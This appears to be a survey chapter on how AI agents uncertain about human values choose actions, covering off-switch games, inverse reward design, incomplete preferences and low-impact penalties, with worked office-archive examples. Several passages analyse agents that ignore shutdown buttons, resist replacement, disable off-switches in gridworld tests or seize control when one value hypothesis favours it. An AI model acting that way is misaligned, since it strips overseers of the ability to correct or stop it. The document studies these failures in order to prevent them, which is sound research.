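Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that when a robot and a human each know something the other doesn't, the robot may have reason not to wait, even if the human is perfectly rational and the two have exactly the same goal. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

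| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, her replies stay the same and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

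If the human knows everything the assistant knows, at least one of the best plans has the assistant always wait. If the human knows only part of it, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant wait less often. The original result therefore no longer applies to an AI system that has read far more of the archive than its employer. Garber and colleagues still assume that asking carries no penalty, that the human and the assistant interact only once, and that they share one payoff.

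*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the argument's assumptions about the AI. The AI might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Uncertainty about values therefore gives an AI a reason to defer only if its way of choosing makes information valuable and it believes the human's answer will provide that information.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

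A robot alone in an unfamiliar place may have nobody to ask, but it does have the proxy reward that its designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should treat that reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and take into account the settings she had in mind when she wrote it.

A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it in places with dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later comes across lava. Alice would want it to avoid the lava, but she didn't design her reward function to cover that case.

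The robot assumes that Alice probably picked a proxy that works well in training. For a candidate true reward w, the probability that she would write a given proxy is proportional to

exp(k × average reward, under w, of the behaviour the proxy produces in training),

where k measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes's theorem combines this with a prior over true rewards to give a posterior, the probabilities after taking the proxy into account. Candidates that reward walking on grass become improbable, because Alice's proxy would have been a poor choice for them. But two candidates that differ only in the value of lava give every training run the same score, so the proxy doesn't favour either. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

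The exact calculation requires summing over every proxy Alice might have written and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats Alice's proxy as though she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour k times.

### Why an average crosses the lava

In this model, a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Averaging a route's reward over many possible sets of weights gives the same result as using the average weights, so a robot that maximises average reward acts as if it were sure of those weights. Rohin Shah pointed out in his comment on Cohen and Hutter's agent that the expected reward of lava is still 0 after inverse reward design, so the robot needs risk-averse planning to avoid it.

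Suppose three posterior samples of a lava cell's value are −1, 0.2 and 0.8, and crossing the cell avoids a detour that would lose 0.4. The samples average 0, so crossing gains 0.4 on average compared with the detour. Crossing loses 0.6 under the worst sample, so a robot that plans for that sample takes the detour.

Bayesians needn't accept this as an objection to expected value. The average is 0 only because the prior gives good and bad surprises equal weight. If Alice thinks unfamiliar terrain is more often dangerous than helpful, the robot's prior should reflect that. With a sufficiently negative average, the robot would avoid the lava without a special rule. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent (2026), which allows for rewards far lower than any it has received, works this way. The off-switch argument would also give the robot a reason to ask Alice before crossing, if it could. Worst-case planning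 is useful when the robot can't ask and nobody knows how lopsided the prior should be.

Worst-case planning over samples also depends on the probabilities, though less visibly. A hypothesis with a probability of 3% appears in 26% of sets of ten samples, but in 95% of sets of a hundred. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) relates the method to value-at-risk, a measure from finance that uses a low percentile of the possible results instead of the lowest. The number of samples roughly determines the percentile, so drawing more samples makes the planning more cautious.

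### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had 5% lava. A literal robot maximised Alice's proxy, and the others each combined one of the two approximations with worst-case planning. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

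| Condition | What went wrong with the proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot could recognise lava, but training gave no evidence about its value. | Inverse reward design avoided the lava that the literal robot crossed. |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like a target to one and like grass to the other. | The robot headed for targets on which both sensors agreed and entered fewer deceptive cells. |
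| Raw observations | Each cell appeared as 50 numbers, with no marker for lava. The proxy came from 1,000 samples of safe terrain. | The robot avoided lava, in much the same pattern as in the first two conditions. |
| Classifier features | A program first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, so it was bound to mislabel lava. | All methods did worse, including inverse reward design. |

The last condition is the closest to practice, where a system usually perceives the world through a trained program, such as the classifier used here. When a map had several lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design also performed worse, because the robot had to infer Alice's wishes from terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

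The planner also had to make the samples comparable before it could take a minimum. The posterior doesn't fix a common zero for them. If one of two actions has the value 0 under every sample, a worst-case planner always picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. The planner therefore subtracted a separate constant from each sample's score, which it could set in three ways:

- It could give the starting position the value 0 under every sample, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The office table does the same with doing nothing.
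- It could give the average behaviour from training the value 0, so that an uncertain robot falls back on what it did there.
- It could compare each route with all the other possible routes under the same sample.

In a preliminary comparison, the second method did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary by case. The choice of zero has wider consequences for an AI's impact.

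The comparison also covered two ways of taking the minimum, in which the planner found the worst sample either for a whole route or for each step separately. The second is harsher, because it may combine a low value for lava from one sample with a low value for grass from another, but it kept the robot out of lava much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because, with only a few samples, there may be no single sample that gives every kind of terrain a low value.

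### After Lavaland

These early experiments used small maps, reward functions that were simple weighted sums, and a simulated designer whose mistakes followed one assumed pattern. The robot also had to solve planning problems repeatedly, which was already a bottleneck on maps of this size. And a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to better results.

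Researchers took up that suggestion in 2019 with active inverse reward design, which asks a person to choose among several candidate reward functions in one training environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the questions to groups of new environments that the robot meets in use. For each environment in a group, a person picks the candidate that leads to the best behaviour, and the robot updates its probabilities and carries them over to the next group. Until it has learned enough, it plans either for the worst of its sampled reward functions or for their average minus a penalty for disagreement among them. Liampas reports that the method was more efficient and accurate than its predecessors and adapted quickly to unfamiliar features. The tests again used small grids, of 12 by 12 cells.

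The same counting problem arises when Hahami and colleagues (2026) weight a language model's reward models equally. If three of five reward models have learned the same mistake, equal weights give that mistake a probability of 60%. Training more models with the same mistake would raise that probability without adding evidence about what people want.

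## The case for leaving some choices unranked

In the office example, maximin picks doing nothing, minimax regret picks tidying, and expected value with equal probabilities picks reorganising the archive. Each rule adds something to the table to get its answer, such as probabilities or a decision to count only the worst case. On the fifth view, the assistant should add nothing. It should rank one action above another when the value hypotheses agree on the order, and otherwise leave the two unranked.

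Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. A gap differs from a tie. If reorganising and doing nothing were equally good, even a slight improvement to reorganising would make it the better choice. But if reorganising gains 0.1 under every hypothesis, it is still worth −7.9 under v3, so the hypotheses still disagree about which option is better.

### Three rules for rejecting actions

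An incomplete ranking may not identify a best action, but it can rule some actions out. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares rules for a person who has a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Three of them can leave several permissible actions. Applied to value hypotheses, they are as follows, from the most permissive to the strictest:

| Rule | The assistant rejects an action if |
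|---|---|
| Interval dominance | its highest worth is below the lowest worth of some other action. |
| Maximality | some other action is better under every hypothesis. |
| E-admissibility | no assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses makes its average worth at least as high as that of every other action. |

If an action's lowest worth exceeds another's highest, the first action is better under every hypothesis. It therefore also has a higher average, whatever probabilities the hypotheses are given. So each rule rejects everything that the rule above it rejects.

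In the office example, all three actions survive interval dominance, because even the lowest of their highest values (0, 4 and 10) is no lower than the best of their worst cases, which is 0. They also survive maximality, since v3 reverses the order that v1 and v2 give. For E-admissibility, reorganising is best if v1 is certain and doing nothing is best if v3 is certain. Tidying isn't best under any single hypothesis, so it needs a mixture. With a probability of 0.5 for v3 and 0.25 for each of the others, the averages are:

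- Tidy a little: 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.25
- Reorganise the archive: 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0
- Do nothing: 0

Tidying survives too, so none of the three rules narrows the choice at all.

The rules differ in other cases. If tidying with labels is available, and the labels add 1 under every hypothesis, interval dominance still keeps plain tidying but maximality rejects it. Maximality and E-admissibility differ if tidying is replaced with a clumsy version worth 1 under v1 and v2 and −2 under v3. Neither doing nothing nor reorganising is better than clumsy tidying under every hypothesis, so maximality keeps it. But doing nothing has a higher average whenever the probability of v3 is above 1/3, and reorganising does whenever it is below 5/11. At least one of these conditions always holds, so E-admissibility rejects clumsy tidying.

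In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) faults maximality because it can permit an action that isn't best under any admissible probabilities. E-admissibility is also flawed, because its verdicts don't follow from comparing options in pairs. It permits clumsy tidying when either rival is the only alternative, but forbids it when both are available. Mogensen prefers maximality on balance, but claims only that it can't be ruled out. In this example, the two rules agree if the AI can randomise. Reorganising with a probability of 1/5 and otherwise doing nothing has expected values of 2, 1.2 and −1.6 under the three hypotheses. This is better than clumsy tidying under each of them, so maximality would also reject clumsy tidying.

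Maximality rejects an action only if another is better under every hypothesis. The better action also has a better worst case, a better best case, a lower maximum regret and a higher average, so none of the rules in the earlier sections would choose the rejected one. Those rules differ only in which of the remaining actions they choose.

### Rankings that cannot be completed

More questions to the employer might close some of the gaps. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that others would remain even if a system learned its objectives from people, because strong ethical intuitions don't always fit into a single ranking. The argument starts from proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. In one of them, four principles lead round in a circle:

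1. Take a population of very happy people. Making them happier still, while adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If the newcomers are numerous enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same level of welfare, slightly above that of the newcomers.
3. Raising everyone equally from that level is an improvement, even if their lives remain barely worth living.
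4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

If we start with the happy population described in the fourth principle, the first three principles imply that the enormous final population is better. This contradicts the fourth principle, so no complete ranking satisfies all four.

A designer could give up one principle, and some philosophers accept that enough barely worthwhile lives would be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into high-stakes systems while people disagree so widely. The designer could instead leave some of the four comparisons open, but at least two would need to be open. If only one were, the other three would together imply a ranking for that pair, and that ranking would contradict the remaining principle.

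Putting probabilities on complete rankings doesn't remove the conflict either. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one principle is broken with probability 1/4 or more.

These theorems are about the size and welfare of populations, which matter to a system that allocates medical care but hardly to one that tidies an archive. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other values, such as freedom and knowledge, and cites recent impossibility results about fairness, but for most values their existence is a conjecture.

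### What forced choices teach an AI

A system that learns from people's choices can misread their preferences if those preferences have gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this with a signalling game, in which one player has private knowledge and sends the other a message. The human knows her own utility function and sends the robot a list of her choices between actions. From these, the robot works out probabilities for the utility functions she might have. It can then carry out a new action, keep the status quo or defer to her, as in the off-switch game.

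A robot that is certain of a human's utility can only lose by deferring to her if she makes mistakes. It must therefore be uncertain about her utility to stay under her supervision, but uncertainty isn't enough, because her errors may still outweigh what the robot would learn by deferring.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that used only its most probable estimate never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty did defer, and differed relatively little from one another.

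The same model shows how a rational person can seem unreliable. Suppose that v1 and v3 are both right, in that the employer cares about order and also about finding things where she left them. By the first standard, reorganising is worth 10 and tidying 4. By the second, they are worth −8 and −1. Neither action is better by both standards, so she can't rank them. If she has to choose anyway, she may weigh the two standards against each other, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately

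Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|)).

Here d₁ and d₂ are how much better x is than y by each standard, t is her average weight on the first standard, τ is the typical variation in that weight, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −0.5/1.3, so she picks reorganising about 35% of the time and tidying about 65%. She would always pick tidying with labels over plain tidying, because it is better by both standards.

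A fully rational person may waver between two options because she can't rank them. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will interpret the wavering as error. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will never defer to her. A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer, although her apparent errors give it less reason to. Benavoli and colleagues therefore object to the usual way of training reward models, which doesn't let people say that they can't compare two answers.

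### How an AI acts on incomplete preferences

They propose letting the person keep both options and having the robot learn several utility functions. In one example, an option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 on two utilities beats one that scores 7.25 and 1.79. The first option is better on the first utility but worse on the second than an option that scores 9.10 and 8.88, so the person keeps both. From 100 choices of this kind, a program recovered two utility functions that imply the same choices.

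The robot then uses dominance to compare acting, keeping the status quo and deferring. If the human is rational, deferring is never dominated. When dominance doesn't settle the choice, the robot takes no action.

That last provision matters a great deal. Suppose the assistant considers reorganising the archive for the employer with two standards. In the model, she keeps the status quo unless the new action is better, so deferring would leave the archive as it is, which is worth 0 by both standards. Going ahead would be worth 10 by one standard and −8 by the other, so neither option is better by both. Deferring and going ahead without asking are therefore both undominated, and the archive is safe only because the assistant does nothing when it is undecided.

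Benavoli and colleagues consider two versions of dominance. One resembles maximality, and the other keeps only actions that are best under at least one utility function, without mixtures. Applied to the office table, the second version would reject tidying, which comes second under every hypothesis, and keep the two extremes.

Benavoli and colleagues don't want any options left unranked when there is a command to shut down. An ordinary utility function could include a bonus for obeying, but enough work would outweigh any fixed bonus. If obeying is worth 50 and each reorganised archive is worth 10, the assistant scores higher by ignoring the command once that lets it finish six archives. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic order, in which the assistant first compares actions by whether they comply with the command, and considers the task only if they are equal in that respect.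 How to implement this in a real system is still an open problem.

### How much the rules permit

A rule that rejects few actions gives little protection. The earlier plan to scan the archive and shred the paper is worth 14 under v1 and −20 under v2 and v3. It is the best action if v1 is true, so all three rules permit it.

Mogensen's main example shows the same permissiveness in a choice between charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, can save a young child's life for about $4,500, by a 2018 estimate. But saving lives also affects population size, economic growth and perhaps the risk of human extinction, and nobody knows whether these effects are good or bad overall. If the evidence allows at least one set of probabilities on which granting wishes does more good,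 maximality permits a donor who cares only about doing good to give to either charity.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* develops one response, which is to set aside the effects we have no idea about. The donor would then compare the lives saved with the wishes granted. This approach is harder to apply to the archive, where the disagreement is about the value of an immediate and foreseeable result.

Eckersley conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Maximality and E-admissibility are too permissive to guarantee this. An agent with an incomplete ranking needn't seize control just because one hypothesis favours it, but both rules still allow it to do so if seizing control is best under that hypothesis.

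A single unlikely hypothesis can greatly change what the rules permit. With v3 in the set, the assistant may take any action in the office table. Without v3, reorganising is better than the other actions under every remaining hypothesis, so the assistant must reorganise. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects to maximality because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, and drawing it slightly differently can change the verdict.

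Designers could let a second rule choose among the permitted actions. People often seem to decide in two stages like this. But maximin, the Hurwicz criterion, minimax regret and expected value never pick an action that maximality rejects, so applying maximality first would usually not change the choice. The incomplete ranking matters in practice only if the assistant treats gaps in it as a reason to do something else, such as ask a question.

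### Two bets and a sure gain

Choices that are permissible one at a time can also add up to a bad result. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a person knows in advance that they will receive two offers in quick succession. Both offers depend on whether a statement H is true, and the probability of H may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

| | H is true | H is false | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
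| Bet A | −10 | 15 | −5 to 10 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taken separately, each bet is better than refusing at some probabilities and worse at others. Maximality therefore lets her refuse A and then refuse B, although accepting both would have guaranteed her 5. Similarly, the assistant may decline both of the jobs described earlier if it considers them one at a time. One job is worth 4 under v1 and −1 under v3, and the other is the reverse, so declining both gives up a gain of 3 under either hypothesis.

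Looking ahead solves the problem for a person who maximises her lowest expected gain. She knows that if she accepts A, she will accept B, because a certain 5 is better than a worst case of −5. She also knows that if she refuses A, she will refuse B and end up with 0. So she accepts A. Chandler proves that this rule always leads her to accept at least one of the bets, provided she remembers her first choice, doesn't change her beliefs about H, and is certain that she will choose rationally later.

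The same foresight doesn't help under the three permissive rules, because they don't determine what she will do next. After accepting A, she may accept or refuse B. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to do either, whether or not she accepts A. If H has a probability of 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 on average and refusing it is worth 5, so she may refuse A. She may then refuse B too, because B has an expected loss of 5 if the probability of H is 0.2.

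Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities. Chandler replies that Elga gave no argument that refusing both bets is irrational, beyond inviting readers to imagine someone who does so. The person also never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither. Maximin avoids the problem, but Mogensen reports that it can require someone to pay to avoid free information, which maximality permits but doesn't require.

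An AI's designers can also solve this by applying maximality to complete policies. The rule then rejects the policy of refusing both bets, because accepting both is better whether or not H is true. To follow the remaining policies, the assistant needs a record of what it has turned down. If it refused the first bet, it must accept the second, which it could have refused had it accepted the first.

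### What handing over the choice requires

An assistant that leaves its options unranked still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better action, treating the options as equally good, and carrying out research that might break the tie. None is ideal. For example, choosing at random could lead the assistant to shred the archive, and a search can succeed only if a clearly better action exists.

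Asking leaves the decision to the person whose values are at stake. In the off-switch game, deferring helps because the human knows what the action is worth to her, and Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor it can learn from. But if the employer's own values leave the options unranked, she may have no settled answer to give. She can still choose, and the assistant can act on her choice, but it shouldn't conclude that she has a fixed ranking, since she might choose differently next month.

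She also needs to be free to say that she can't compare the options, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens if she does. If the default is to leave the archive alone, her uncertainty always leads to doing nothing, even though that was only one of the permitted actions.

The assistant should present the options as complete plans, because an employer who hears about the two jobs on different days can turn both down as easily as the assistant can. She must also be willing to disagree with the assistant. Eckersley warns that people often overlook important ethical principles and make chains of decisions with bad consequences, and that they can be too reluctant to question decision-support tools.

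Finally, her choice depends on which options the AI shows her. Interval dominance could produce a long list that includes both plain tidying and tidying with labels. A rule that keeps only actions that are best under at least one hypothesis would produce a short list, but it would leave out tidying, which might be the compromise she wanted.

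## Does a worst-case rule keep an AI's impact low?

Maximality permits the assistant to shred the archive as long as one hypothesis favours it, whereas under maximin one hypothesis can be enough to rule it out. Jessica Taylor used this feature of maximin, which she calls minimax, in her design for a low-impact AI, along with a rule for setting each hypothesis's zero point.

### Taylor's agent

Let V be the set of value hypotheses, X the outcome, π a policy, and O the observations that tell the AI which world it is in. The AI picks the policy with the highest value of

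min over v in V of E[v(X) | O, π],

where E is the expected value. The designers first shift every hypothesis so that shutting down at once has an expected worth of zero:

E[v(X) | O, shutdown] = 0 for every v in V.

Shutdown then has a worst case of 0, so the AI will choose another policy only if that policy has an expected worth of at least 0 under every hypothesis. If the correct hypothesis is in V, people can expect to do at least as well as if the AI had shut down. In the office table, doing nothing is already worth 0 under every hypothesis, and the assistant does nothing.

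The guarantee covers expected worth given O, so bad luck can still cause a loss. O also has to be detailed. An AI that didn't know which universe it was in might plan to sacrifice v2 to v1 in ours and v1 to v2 in another, so that neither lost on average. If v2 is correct, people in our universe would bear the loss. The AI therefore needs all the information its designers have, which Taylor found worrying because nobody can write down everything they remember. The AI must also estimate what would happen without it, which raises difficult questions such as whether people would build a safe AI by themselves.

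The rule can stop the AI from doing anything. If V contains both v and its opposite, −v, any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, and shutting down may be the only policy the rule allows. If only v1 and v2 were possible, the assistant would reorganise the archive, with a worst case of 6. Adding −v2 to the set lowers that worst case to −6, so the assistant stops.

To get some work out of the AI, Taylor considered giving it a goal u with a small weight ε. It then maximises

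ε × E[u(X) | O, π, u] + min over v in V of E[v(X) | O, π, v].

The u and v written after the policy let the outcome depend on which hypothesis is true, since people with different values behave differently. The AI can still shut down, so it never accepts an expected loss greater than ε times what it gains on u by not shutting down.

Suppose the assistant's goal is order, so that u is v1. Doing nothing scores 0, tidying scores 4ε − 1, and reorganising scores 10ε − 8. The assistant tidies if ε is between 0.25 and about 1.17. In this example, each action's best case is also its value under v1, so the rule is equivalent to the Hurwicz criterion with ε = (1 − η)/η.

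This version may not shut down when told to. Taylor intended a press of the shutdown button to count as evidence against u, so that the AI would pursue u less. But by then the AI may have caused a loss under some hypothesis in V. Once u no longer matters, repairing that loss may raise the minimum more than stopping would. An assistant that had tidied the papers might ignore the button and go through the employer's diary to work out where each paper used to be. A smaller ε limits the loss that needs repair, but people might not trust the AI's calculations enough to rely on that limit.

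A commenter also objected that the AI might try to prevent its own replacement if one of its hypotheses is a mistake and it predicts that people will notice and replace it with an AI that lacks the mistake. Taylor answered that the status quo includes people building the later AI, so her agent won't make the outcome worse by that AI's values than it would otherwise have been. She granted that this fails if the later AI's values aren't in V.

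### How the zero point decides the choice

The same commenter pointed out that a hypothesis with much lower numbers than the others would determine the AI's decisions. If we subtract 20 from every value under v3, each action's worst case comes from v3, and v1 and v2 no longer matter. Taylor replied that setting the value of the status quo to zero under every hypothesis mostly prevents this, although the AI may still put more resources into a hypothesis whose value is hard to raise above zero.

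Her reply shows how much maximin's choice depends on the baseline. Adding 12 to every value under v3 makes that column 12, 11 and 4. The preferences under v3 stay the same, but the three worst cases are now 0, 3 and 4. Maximin therefore picks the reorganisation, which would destroy the employer's filing system if v3 is true. The assistant does nothing if the shift is below 1, tidies if it is between 1 and 11, and reorganises if it is above 11.

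Minimax regret doesn't depend on the shift, but it does depend on the unit. Multiplying the original v3 column by 20 gives 0, −20 and −160. The largest regrets are then 10 for doing nothing, 20 for tidying and 160 for reorganising, so the assistant switches from tidying to doing nothing. The table compares all five positions, with η = 0.6 for the Hurwicz criterion and equal probabilities for expected value.

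| Rule | Original values | 12 added to v3 | v3 multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Do nothing | Reorganise | Do nothing |
| Hurwicz criterion | Tidy | Reorganise | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret | Tidy | Tidy | Do nothing |
| Expected value | Reorganise | Reorganise | Do nothing |
| Maximality | All three permitted | All three permitted | All three permitted |

Multiplying a hypothesis's values by a positive number can't turn a loss into a gain, so Taylor's guarantee holds whatever units the hypotheses use. The units matter only when the AI chooses among actions that cause no loss. If one action is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second, and another action is worth 2 under both, maximin picks the second action. If we multiply the first hypothesis's values by 10, maximin picks the first action.

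Even with the right zeros, a rule that avoids losses can allow a large impact. Suppose the assistant could get the employer a second room by having her neighbours moved out, and this would be worth 30 under all three hypotheses. Maximin would choose it, because none of the hypotheses gives any weight to the neighbours. Taylor's agent avoids changing the world only where the change would be a loss under some hypothesis in V.

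### Penalising change itself

Other researchers have tried to limit an AI's impact without comparing worst cases. They let the AI pursue its goal but deduct something for the changes it makes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u is the goal, R measures impact and μ is the weight on impact. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no achievement can justify an enormous impact. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that world possible, they imagine that the start signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failure.

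One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's impact is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that an AI couldn't take over the world without affecting some of them. Another measure uses a large set of utility functions, meant to include everything people may care about. It takes the largest change in expected utility under any of them. Like a worst-case rule, this measure depends on the most extreme result in the set, but it counts gains as well as losses.

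The weight μ is hard to set. The designers could start with a very high μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a small reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The office assistant behaves like this under their second measure. If u is v1, tidying has a goal value of 4 and a largest change of 4, and reorganising has 10 for both. The scores are 4 − 4μ and 10 − 10μ, so the assistant reorganises if μ is below 1, does nothing if μ is above 1, and never strictly prefers to tidy.

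They also suggest ways to allow one large effect that people want. Two AIs could each calculate one coordinate for a laser that deflects an asteroid, each planning as though the other were switched off. Each would then expect the laser to miss, so neither would count its own output as having a large impact. This works only if neither can find out that the other is running. Many low-impact AIs may still have a large impact together.

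### Which world to compare with

Later researchers tested penalties on agents that learn by trial and error in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of a baseline state from the choice of how to measure the current state's departure from it. Their agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d(s; s′), where d(s; s′) is the measured departure of the current state s from the baseline state s′, and β is a weight.

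Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here N is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can't get there. In the usual version, R decreases as the number of steps the agent needs increases. Breaking a hundred vases removes access to more states than breaking one, so it has a higher penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives both the maximum penalty.

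Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began. The agent then has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If the employer filed a letter while the assistant was working, the assistant might take it out again.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. This can lead to offsetting, where the agent collects its reward and then undoes the good it has done.
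- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each action has a penalty only once, so there is nothing to offset. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to predict what would follow from each of the two states if it then did nothing.

The tests used three maps, with scores averaged over 20 runs, where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. On the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. On the second map, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt. With the inaction baseline and the usual version of relative reachability, it scored 0 because it put the vase back and let it break.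 With no penalty, it scored 0.98. The third map tests whether the agent pushes a box into a corner from which it can't be recovered. The agent scored 0 with no penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability, whichever baseline was used.

These results may overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each map, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Someone who didn't know those preferences couldn't choose β this way.

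Taylor's zero is an inaction baseline, because she compares every policy with shutting down at the start. Her agent might keep running to do repair work after someone presses the button. This resembles offsetting, because in both cases the agent acts to bring the world back to its baseline.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could still collect of auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

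PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the proxy reward and λ is the weight on the penalty. SCALE makes the penalty less dependent on the size of the auxiliary rewards. In the experiments it was the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅). The method is called attainable utility preservation.

The auxiliary rewards don't need to resemble what the designer wants. Breaking expensive equipment makes it harder to achieve many different goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue the designer's goal. Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated reward functions and found that as few as five were enough.

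The method was tested on five maps. On each, the agent could get a reward of 1 and received a hidden penalty of 2 if it caused that map's side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Maps passed | Side effects it caused |
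|---|---|---|
| Full method, with stepwise inaction | 5 | None |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, with inaction | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
| Starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | 4 | Vase |
| Penalty for lost ability only | 4 | Off-switch |
| No model for predicting delayed effects | 4 | Off-switch |

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that stays on can do more than one that is shut down, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't count disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Their agent disabled the switch when penalized only for decreases, but not when penalized for any change. However, penalizing any change can also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

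Taylor's rule has the same weakness as a losses-only penalty. It protects the off-switch only if disabling the switch lowers expected worth under some hypothesis in V. If the hypotheses in V are only about filing, disabling the switch wouldn't lower expected worth under any of them, so the rule wouldn't protect it.

Adding a constant to one auxiliary reward function does not change PENALTY, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The relative units of the functions still matter. If we multiply one function by 20, a change in the agent's ability to pursue it counts 20 times as much. Minimax regret is also unaffected by added constants but sensitive to relative units.

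### Counting only losses to others

Both methods measure what the agent itself can still do, which may differ from what matters to the people around it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead use a probability distribution over value functions, which describe how well others can expect to do after the agent finishes. When it reaches a final state s′, the agent adds to its own reward

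γ × α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

Here s₀ is the starting state (used as the baseline), γ is the discount on later rewards, and α₂ is the weight on others. The agent's reward falls if somebody's prospects fall, but the agent gains nothing if they improve.

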